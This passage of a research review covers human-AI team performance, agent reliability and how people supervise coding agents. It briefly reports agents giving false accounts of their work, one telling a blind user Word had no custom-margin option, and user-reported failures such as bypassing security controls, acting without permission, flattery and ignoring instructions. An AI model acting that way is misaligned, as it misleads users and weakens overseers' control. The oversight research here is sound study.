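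But the effect of reliability did not come through trust or awareness. The model showed no link between the agents' reliability and people's trust, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. People seem to have barely noticed that one pair of agents was off course most of the time. In the model, the agents' erratic spells raised the team's captures directly, while trust and awareness explained differences between people. Rodriguez tried 46 versions of the model and presents the result as exploratory.

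### Random moves that free a group

*Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports a larger experiment that shows more clearly why noise can help. In it, 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose orange, green or purple and could see only the colours of their immediate neighbours. The group had five minutes to make sure no two neighbours shared a colour, and everyone earned more if it finished sooner.

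In some networks, simple programs called bots held three of the positions. The researchers varied how often the bots moved at random and where they sat in the network. Bots that sat in central positions and moved with a small amount of randomness cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%, and helped most when the colouring problem was hard.

The group needs random moves because sensible ones can leave it stuck. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are orange. Each also has a green neighbour and a purple one. Ann clashes with one neighbour now, and would still clash with one if she changed to green or purple. Ben is in the same position, so neither has a reason to change. The solution may be for Ann's green neighbour, Cora, to turn purple, which would let Ann turn green. But Cora has no clash, so she sees no reason to change.

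A bot in Cora's position that occasionally changes colour at random can free Ann without detecting that she is stuck. A bot that always made the best move it could see would stay green, as a sensible person would. The economist Simon Gächter compares the players' problem to that of hunters who could catch a large animal together but are each tempted to chase a rabbit alone. In both cases, what looks best to each individual can keep the group from the best result.

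Shirado and Christakis found that the bots made the game easier for their own neighbours and also changed how people played with one another, which spread the benefit to parts of the network not directly connected to the bots. A follow-up, *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021), found that random choices also help groups made up only of artificial agents, so the benefit does not depend entirely on human reactions.

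Even here, most random changes do harm by creating a new clash. Small amounts of noise work because the bot's neighbours have time to adjust between its random moves. If the bot changed colour constantly, they would have no stable colour to adjust to. The noise also helps only because the group is searching for an arrangement and can get trapped in a bad one. When a person catches a ball with a partner whose moves are scattered, there is no such trap, so the scatter only adds error. Play in the colouring game also stopped as soon as the colours fitted. If a team had to keep its solution in place, such as a crew following an agreed schedule, the same random moves would break it.

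## Meta-analyses of human-AI team performance

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether adding an AI improves a team, so researchers have pooled hundreds of them. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To compare studies that measured different things, it can express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

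The largest such analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI up to October 2026. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). At that size, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the teams on average did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.35), so they fell short of synergy.

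These two averages come from largely different evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The others can show whether people performed better with the AI, but not whether the team performed better than the AI alone.

### How AI agents found and coded the studies

AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 analysis, and they repeat it on a schedule to add new papers. In June 2026, the researchers searched two databases and collected the studies listed in twelve earlier reviews, which gave 1,759 records. An agent then followed citations to and from every qualifying paper, which expanded the pool to 15,495. A screening agent kept 2,403 of these after reading titles and abstracts, and another agent accepted 420 after looking for the full texts.

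Each paper had to be in English, peer-reviewed, and describe an experiment in which people worked with generative AI. It also had to report performance with and without the AI in enough detail to calculate an effect size. The agent recorded each combination of experiment, condition and outcome separately, so one paper could have several effect sizes. It also coded features of each study, such as the type of task and whether the person and the AI divided the work.

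As a sanity check, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also had an auditing agent, built on a different company's model, repeat a random sample of 30 decisions at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers attribute the full-text disagreements to papers the agent could not open.

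With samples of 30, agreement of 83% is compatible with anything from about two thirds to 93% overall, and finding no errors is compatible with errors in up to a tenth of all the papers. Two models may also misread a paper in the same way. Missing papers may be a bigger problem than misread ones, because the agents needed a readable copy of each paper and, outside one publisher's library, looked for it only in open-access sources.

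The main results hold without outliers. Excluding 8 outliers among the 54 experiments shrinks the teams' loss against the better partner working alone to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Excluding 49 outliers among the 451 reduces the gain over people alone to 0.45. However, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The true gain may therefore be below the estimated 0.53.

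### Relative skill and other differences between studies

A moderator is a feature associated with larger or smaller effects. In the 2026 analysis, the strongest moderator of people's gains was which partner performed better alone. AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI was better alone, but not when the person was (p = 0.007). AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, in which people choose among options or estimate a number. In creation tasks, such as writing, people and AI performed about equally well alone.

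Several other features also mattered:

- Teams that divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, gained more over people alone (p = 0.005) and came out better against the stronger partner (p = 0.031).
- People gained more when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002).
- Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less than other participants (p < 0.001).
- Gains over people alone also varied with the kind of output the task required (p < 0.001) and the kind of data it involved (p = 0.003).

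Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. They tested each feature separately, although features overlap across studies, and did not correct for the number of tests. The link between divided work and synergy would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for even two tests.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to test the AI alone, so all 370 effect sizes can be compared with both the human-alone and AI-alone baselines.

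| Group of effect sizes in the 2024 analysis | Team against the better partner (g) | Team against the person alone (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Simple statistical models | −0.59 | 0.58 |
| Deep learning models | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Published in 2020 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
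| Published in 2021 | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Published in 2022 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Published in 2023 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

When the AI was stronger, the team improved more over the person working alone but fell further short of its better member working alone. An employer who looks only at how much staff improved with the AI would therefore be most satisfied in the cases where the team fell furthest short of the AI alone.

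The gain in creation tasks was estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified some images and gave a person those it expected the person to classify better. The team reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote alone.

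The 2026 analysis includes no older AI, so generative and older systems can be compared only across the two analyses, which share almost no studies. Generative AI produced a slightly smaller gain over people alone (0.53 against 0.64) and a slightly larger loss against whichever partner did better alone (−0.35 against −0.23). Both differences could be due to chance. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 figures mostly describe simple classifiers and may not apply to current systems. The newer figures weaken that objection, but not for the latest models, because peer review delays the publication of studies on them.

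The losses in the 2024 analysis had shrunk every year and disappeared by 2022. If that trend had continued, teams with generative AI should have done clearly better than either partner alone, but they did not. One possible reason is that generative AI was often the stronger partner in decision tasks, where people find it hardest to add anything.

### The cost of overruling a stronger agent

A simple example shows the same pattern, in which the team does better than the person but worse than the AI. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63 questions and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the remaining 34, of which the AI gets 27 right and the person gets 7.

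Now suppose the person overrules the AI on 20 of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random. About 4 of these overrides correct a mistake and 16 throw away a right answer. The team therefore gets 78 questions right, which is 8 more than the person alone and 12 fewer than the AI alone. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the same result from three parts:

team accuracy = p_H × p_A + p_H × (1 − p_A) × R + (1 − p_H) × p_A × T

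p_H and p_A are the accuracies of the person and the AI. R is the share of wrong advice that people reject when their own answer was right, and T is the share of right advice that they accept when their own answer was wrong. In the example, R is 0.59 and T is 0.41, so the team's accuracy is 0.63 + 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.78.

When a question has two possible answers, each time the person overrules the AI, the team gains or loses one correct answer, so more than half of these overrides must be right for the team to beat the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the AI is the stronger partner and the team keeps any answer on which both agree. When questions have more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change the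 team's score. The person then needs to be right more often than the AI on the questions where they overrule it.

In the example, 20 overrides would match the AI's score only if 10 were right, but the person knows better than the AI on just 7 questions. Even if they overrode the AI on all 7, the other 13 overrides would lower the team's score to 84. To match the AI, this person would have to overrule it less often. With 8 overrides, 6 of them right, the team would score 94. *Beyond AI advice* analyses an arrangement in which a second, equally skilled person settles disagreements. Using it for all 34 disagreements here would give a score of about 87, still lower than the AI alone.

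Relative skill matters so much partly because people tend to favour their own judgment, as Zonca and colleagues found, and this tendency does much less harm when the person is the stronger partner. Suppose the person in the example keeps their own answer in 80% of disagreements, again chosen at random. The team scores 74, which is 16 points below the AI. If the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, the same habit gives a score of 86, only 4 points below the person.

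It cannot explain why teams with a stronger person gain, because 86 is still less than 90. Those people must recognise some of the cases where the AI is right and they are wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and teams 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and teams 90%. This fits the explanation, but the tasks differ in other ways, and the AI's mistakes on birds may have been easier to spot.

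Human-AI teams can perform much worse than a strong AI alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which physicians scored a median of 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. Teams achieved synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was the stronger partner and most overrides were wrong. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their data do not show that clinicians became less willing to intervene. A stronger AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct, so clinicians who overrule it as often as before will more often be wrong to do so.

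In two of the three successes, clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and the gains were about 1.5% and 3%. The third was a 9% gain in reading spinal X-rays, but it may not be reliable because only seven orthopaedists took part and they read 12 images.

People can also improve on strong agents, as the trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' study did. The teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three quarters if they had always chosen the better of their two agents' answers. Their final answers differed from both agents' answers on only 7.7% of questions. The extra correct answers can only have come from those questions, so the teams must have been right on most of them.

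### What pooled studies cannot show

Neither analysis reports how an agent's variance affects a team. The 2024 analysis averages each participant's results over all trials, and none of its moderators describes the pattern of the AI's errors. An AI that fails on every question about music looks the same in this data as one that fails at random if their averages match, but a person can learn to work around only the first. Such differences may partly explain why similar experiments give results that vary so much.

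The results vary widely. I² is the percentage of variation between results that exceeds what chance in sampling people would produce. For teams compared with their better partner, it was 97.7% in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. If the true effects in the 2024 analysis follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. Similarly, teams beat their better partner in 140 (44%) of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks. The average effect of −0.23 is therefore poor evidence about how any particular team will perform.

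A meta-analysis on a narrow topic can still be inconclusive when few studies exist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Two measured how accurately clinicians made diagnoses or interpreted results. Together they suggest that accuracy was 1.59 times as high with a language model, but the uncertainty ranges from 0.08 times to almost 33 times, so the model could have greatly harmed or greatly improved accuracy.

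Performance scores also do not show whether a team did worse than its better partner alone because of overreliance or underreliance, which call for different remedies. They do not account for the harm from rare, serious errors either. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent a few very harmful mistakes.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded the design of the same 74 papers. They found that only two of the 370 effect sizes came from systems that acted unless the person vetoed the action. None came from people doing several tasks at once, the condition under which people in the flight simulation stopped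 noticing failures. The pooled results therefore provide little evidence about shared control, or about whether people watch a near-optimal agent closely enough.

Participants also had little chance to learn. The median experiment had 30 trials, and only 98 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions that showed people the correct answers. With this feedback, the effect size for teams relative to the better partner alone was about 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative because neither figure clearly differed from zero.

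The gap between experiments with and without feedback was wider when the AI explained its answers. In those experiments, the effect was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people judge an AI only if they can find out whether it was right. This would fit the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who got no feedback did not benefit from an adviser's good record. But only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online experiments, so they do not show what people learn about an AI they use at work for months.

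## Observations of people working with deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers scripted the agent or fixed its error rate. The AI agents people use at work make errors that nobody has planned, and their makers may replace them every few months. Benchmarks show how much these agents vary, and company logs, interviews and a diary study show how people treat them.

### How consistent current agents are

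In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. One benchmark had 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and working with files. The other had 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

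Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts the same task. If it succeeds on a share p of its five attempts, the task's score is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds five times or fails five times, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

The consistency score distinguishes between agents A and B, the hypothetical agents in the decision-theory calculations. Agent A, whose failures are random, would average about 0.49 over five attempts, while agent B, which always fails on the same tasks, would score 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website run by the same researchers, lists the real agents' scores, apparently averaged over the two benchmarks. The fourth column below is derived from the consistency score.

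| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that two attempts at a task end differently | Chance that the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical agent A | 80% | 0.49 | 32% | – | – |
| Hypothetical agent B | 80% | 1.00 | 0% | – | – |
| Most accurate agent tested | 80.0% | 0.85 | 9% | 54% | 0.85 |
| Most consistent agent tested | 79.0% | 0.87 | 8% | 66% | 0.86 |
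| Least consistent agent tested | 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 64% | 0.80 |
| Least accurate agent tested | 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 57% | 0.69 |

Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models. It is low by the standards of aviation software, but the best agents are much closer to agent B than to agent A. When the most accurate agent fails a task, a second attempt succeeds only about 23% of the time, and when it succeeds, a second attempt fails about 6% of the time. Most of the variation its users see therefore comes from differences between tasks, which people can learn to work around if they can tell which tasks it tends to fail.

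The agent's stated confidence gives people little help in deciding which answers to check. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The most accurate agent was more confident in a success than in a failure only 54% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Recent agents have become better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that is 80% confident about everything and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

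Users also add variation through how they word their requests. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Two people who ask for the same thing in different words may therefore form different opinions of the same agent.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose only slightly, while accuracy rose a great deal. In the tracker's latest update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the general-assistant tasks. New models made small gains on the customer-service tasks.

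Part of this gap comes from how the score works. Every agent already scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so that component had little room to rise. Consistency can also fall before it rises as an agent improves from 17% accuracy to 50% and then 80%, as it does in the table, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Accuracy did improve faster than reliability, but this does not mean that the newer agents are as erratic to work with as the old ones.

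Consistency figures from the paper's first version are not comparable with these. The original formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, even one with four successes out of five, which made agents look far less consistent. The researchers have since corrected the formula and closed three loopholes that had let agents find the answers to the general-assistant tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. They note that coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer can catch their mistakes. Records from the companies that sell these assistants show how closely programmers check the work.

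### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. For most of the period studied, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

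Anthropic explains the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users review each action before it happens and can refuse it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

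The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Interruptions are also still uncommon. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were spread evenly, about 19% of a new user's typical sessions would contain one, compared with 31% of an experienced user's. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn offers more occasions to interrupt, so the rate per turn could rise even if people watched no more closely.

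The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Someone who disliked the agent would already have left. The rise from 20% to 40% may therefore be partly due to such users leaving, rather than to people changing their behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have learned that they could turn the prompts off, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

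Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people relying more on an agent as it becomes more capable. But the agent's model classified which tasks had succeeded, and over the same months the product changed and staff gained practice with it. Employees were not randomly assigned stronger or weaker agents, so the figures cannot show how much of the drop in interventions came from the agent's improvement.

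The longest turns provide a slightly better test of whether reliance follows capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, but it should have jumped if people adjusted to capability at once. Gao and Lee's model of trust would produce gradual growth, because it assumes that trust lags behind performance. So would steady product improvements and increasingly ambitious projects. Most people's use barely changed over this period, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

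Anthropic argues that people allow the agent less independence than it could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this cannot be compared directly with the length of a turn, because METR measures how long a person would take and a turn measures how long the agent runs. At that success rate, whether it makes sense to leave the agent alone depends on whether the user would notice a failure. A failure that is easy to spot wastes a little time, but one that goes unnoticed may do enough harm to outweigh the time the agent saved.

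Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If people checked most where failure was most likely, involvement would rise with complexity, unless complex tasks took much more effort to check. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Agents partly make up for the reduced oversight by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

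### What people do with permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. About a quarter of sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

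A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that many people click without reading, though Anthropic suggests it does. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person who refuses only dangerous requests would approve 99.9% of all requests. The important thing to measure is how people respond to the rare bad request, and Anthropic paid for an experiment that did so.

A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

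This experiment had over a thousand people, so it is far more precise than the earlier monitoring experiments on a single failure. The true rate for testers like these is probably between 12% and 16%, but it is less certain that this rate applies to working programmers. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of their own, and they may have cared less than someone whose project was at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the laboratory findings on complacency, but it may be partly because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

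The result also supported a decision Anthropic wanted to justify. From 14 August 2026, the company replaced most permission requests with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except where people had chosen their own settings. Data from later months will therefore include far more unattended sessions, but the increase will be weak evidence that people trust the agent more.

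The difference between requests and plans suggests that people save their attention for decisions where their own judgment counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this interpretation. It estimates, from about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. However, users may reject a plan because they want something different, even if they find no mistake in it.

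### Experts who hand over more

The same analysis used a model to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. The agent typically took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above.

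In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters were less willing than their colleagues to follow the AI, while expert users of the coding agent gave it more work per instruction. Both findings can be true because the recruiters received a fixed recommendation that their skill could not improve, whereas programmers who describe a problem precisely get better work from the agent. The same model is in effect more capable for an expert than for a novice, so the expert is right to rely on it more.

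When a session hit a problem such as an error or a failed test, novices gave up with no code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A novice who stops after a bad session may never learn that a better instruction would have worked.

The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less expert. The researchers compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, which makes it less likely that experts did better only because they chose easier work, but does not make the two ratings independent.

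### Whether watching catches mistakes

Logs show whether a person interrupted the agent, but they rarely show which errors the person missed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, counted missed errors in a laboratory. Thirty-six people who knew Python, from beginners to advanced programmers, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. On the last two it had a silent defect, and the checks passed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

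In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They went beyond the required check in 65 cases but produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35, and in five of those they looked at the evidence without understanding what it meant. In the cases they got wrong, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. An interface that recorded only activity would have made most of these people look like diligent reviewers.

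In the same study, people fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but only until the agent next succeeds. They describe this as suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

Fading attention alone would not explain so large a drop. When the silent defect came before the visible one within a round of three tasks, people fixed it in 39% of cases. If the extra scrutiny had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to chance or to differences between the six people and the others. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those cases came in the second round, after everyone had encountered a visible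 failure in the first.

Learning the outcome seems to have had a longer effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been right. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often aimed at something that could be wrong, and they interpreted the results better. The improvement fits what Jones and colleagues found about feedback, but practice could also explain it, since nobody did the second round without feedback.

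People with more skill in Python caught more defects, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no more thorough and caught no more defects than people who seldom did. This casts some doubt on the idea that experienced users of Claude Code have become better supervisors by using it, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

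The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. Several said they checked less once the system had done well. One stopped examining its work after deciding it was doing a good job, and another watched videos while the agent worked. Some chose to check less because the task did not matter much. Others realised only afterwards that they had done so, including one who found that the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Checking less can therefore be a sensible way to save effort or a lapse, and the same person may do both.

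Developers who do try to keep up may check the wrong things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises two of the shortcuts that Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found among experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. The second shortcut lets silent defects through. The first makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because careful review of a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it.

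Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that people get worse at overseeing agents over time, because repeated approvals tire them and handing over the work leaves them with less of the skill they need to judge it. They base this argument on earlier research on automation rather than new measurements, and the fatigue is better supported than the loss of skill. The testers who saw more permission requests refused fewer dangerous commands, but none of these studies followed the same developers long enough to see whether their judgment declined.

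### The failures people notice and put up with

How often an agent departs from its plan is hard to measure, but users complain about it regularly. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those that described a failure in how an agent carried out delegated work. They left out plain inability, such as failing to solve a programming problem. About 3% of the posts qualified, describing 6,623 failures. The agent departed from an agreed or expected plan in 11.5% of these failures, ignored an explicit instruction in 13%, and kept running without making progress in 15%, the largest group.

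These shares come from posts about failures that annoyed or alarmed people, so they leave out failures that nobody noticed. To get closer to what users experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegate tasks to agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Participants read short scenarios covering five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each kind, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and whether they would delegate again.

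The failures that people rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, such as bypassing a security control or acting without permission on something important. The failures they had experienced were more often easy to notice, such as flattery or giving in when the user was wrong. This is partly inevitable, because people can't report failures they missed.

Even someone who updates their beliefs sensibly will count each unnoticed failure as a success. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its user notices three of every ten failures. The user will come to believe that it fails 3% of the time. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile when the failure rate was above 3.7%, so this user would stop checking an agent that they ought to check every time. The loss is greater if the missed failures are also the serious ones.

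Memory further distorts people's impression of an agent. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Thirteen of the 16 people who later read about excessive flattery said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. One participant had thrown away an agent's unwanted changes and redone the work by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious.

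These people may have learned from experience that such failures are manageable. They tended to propose clearer instructions or more checking of the output, while people who were only imagining the failure more often proposed limiting what the agent was allowed to do. But the survey recruited current, frequent users. People who had given up on agents after a serious failure were unlikely to be included, so the survey probably overstates how readily people forgive an agent.

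### People who stop asking

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) observed some of that withdrawal in *Are We There Yet?* For three weeks, eight blind people used a prototype agent, running on GPT-5, that could operate desktop programs for them. They normally work with a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen, and many programs are hard to use that way. Participants gave the agent 1,258 commands during their ordinary work.

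The agent completed 52.5% of the commands. It usually managed direct requests, such as changing a font or inserting a table, but was less dependable when an option was hidden behind several menus or a request had several requirements. It partly completed about a third of the commands, finishing on average 68% of the steps before it failed. In one case it reported that Microsoft Word had no option for the custom margins a participant wanted, although it did. A person who relies on the agent to find out what is on the screen cannot easily tell that such a report is false.

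In interviews afterwards, some participants said that they had avoided using the agent for sensitive matters such as banking and passwords. Some had also stopped giving it kinds of task on which it had failed repeatedly. After it had trouble with advanced formatting in Word, some avoided using it for similar editing in OneNote. This was reasonable because both programs hide many of their controls in similar menus, and the researchers found that the agent often looked for controls in the wrong place in both. Generalising like this counted as a mistake in the experiment on beliefs that carry over between tasks. Even when it is reasonable, it has the drawback that a participant who no longer asks the agent to format a document will not discover when a newer model can do it.

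The 52.5% success rate covers only the commands that people still thought worth giving, as Kodandaram and colleagues point out. If participants dropped the kinds of task the agent did worst, its success rate would rise even if the agent had not improved. The same selection affects a company's studies of its own product. A programmer who gives up on a coding agent after ten bad sessions never reaches 750 sessions, so the logs of experienced users include only people for whom the agent worked well enough that they kept using it.
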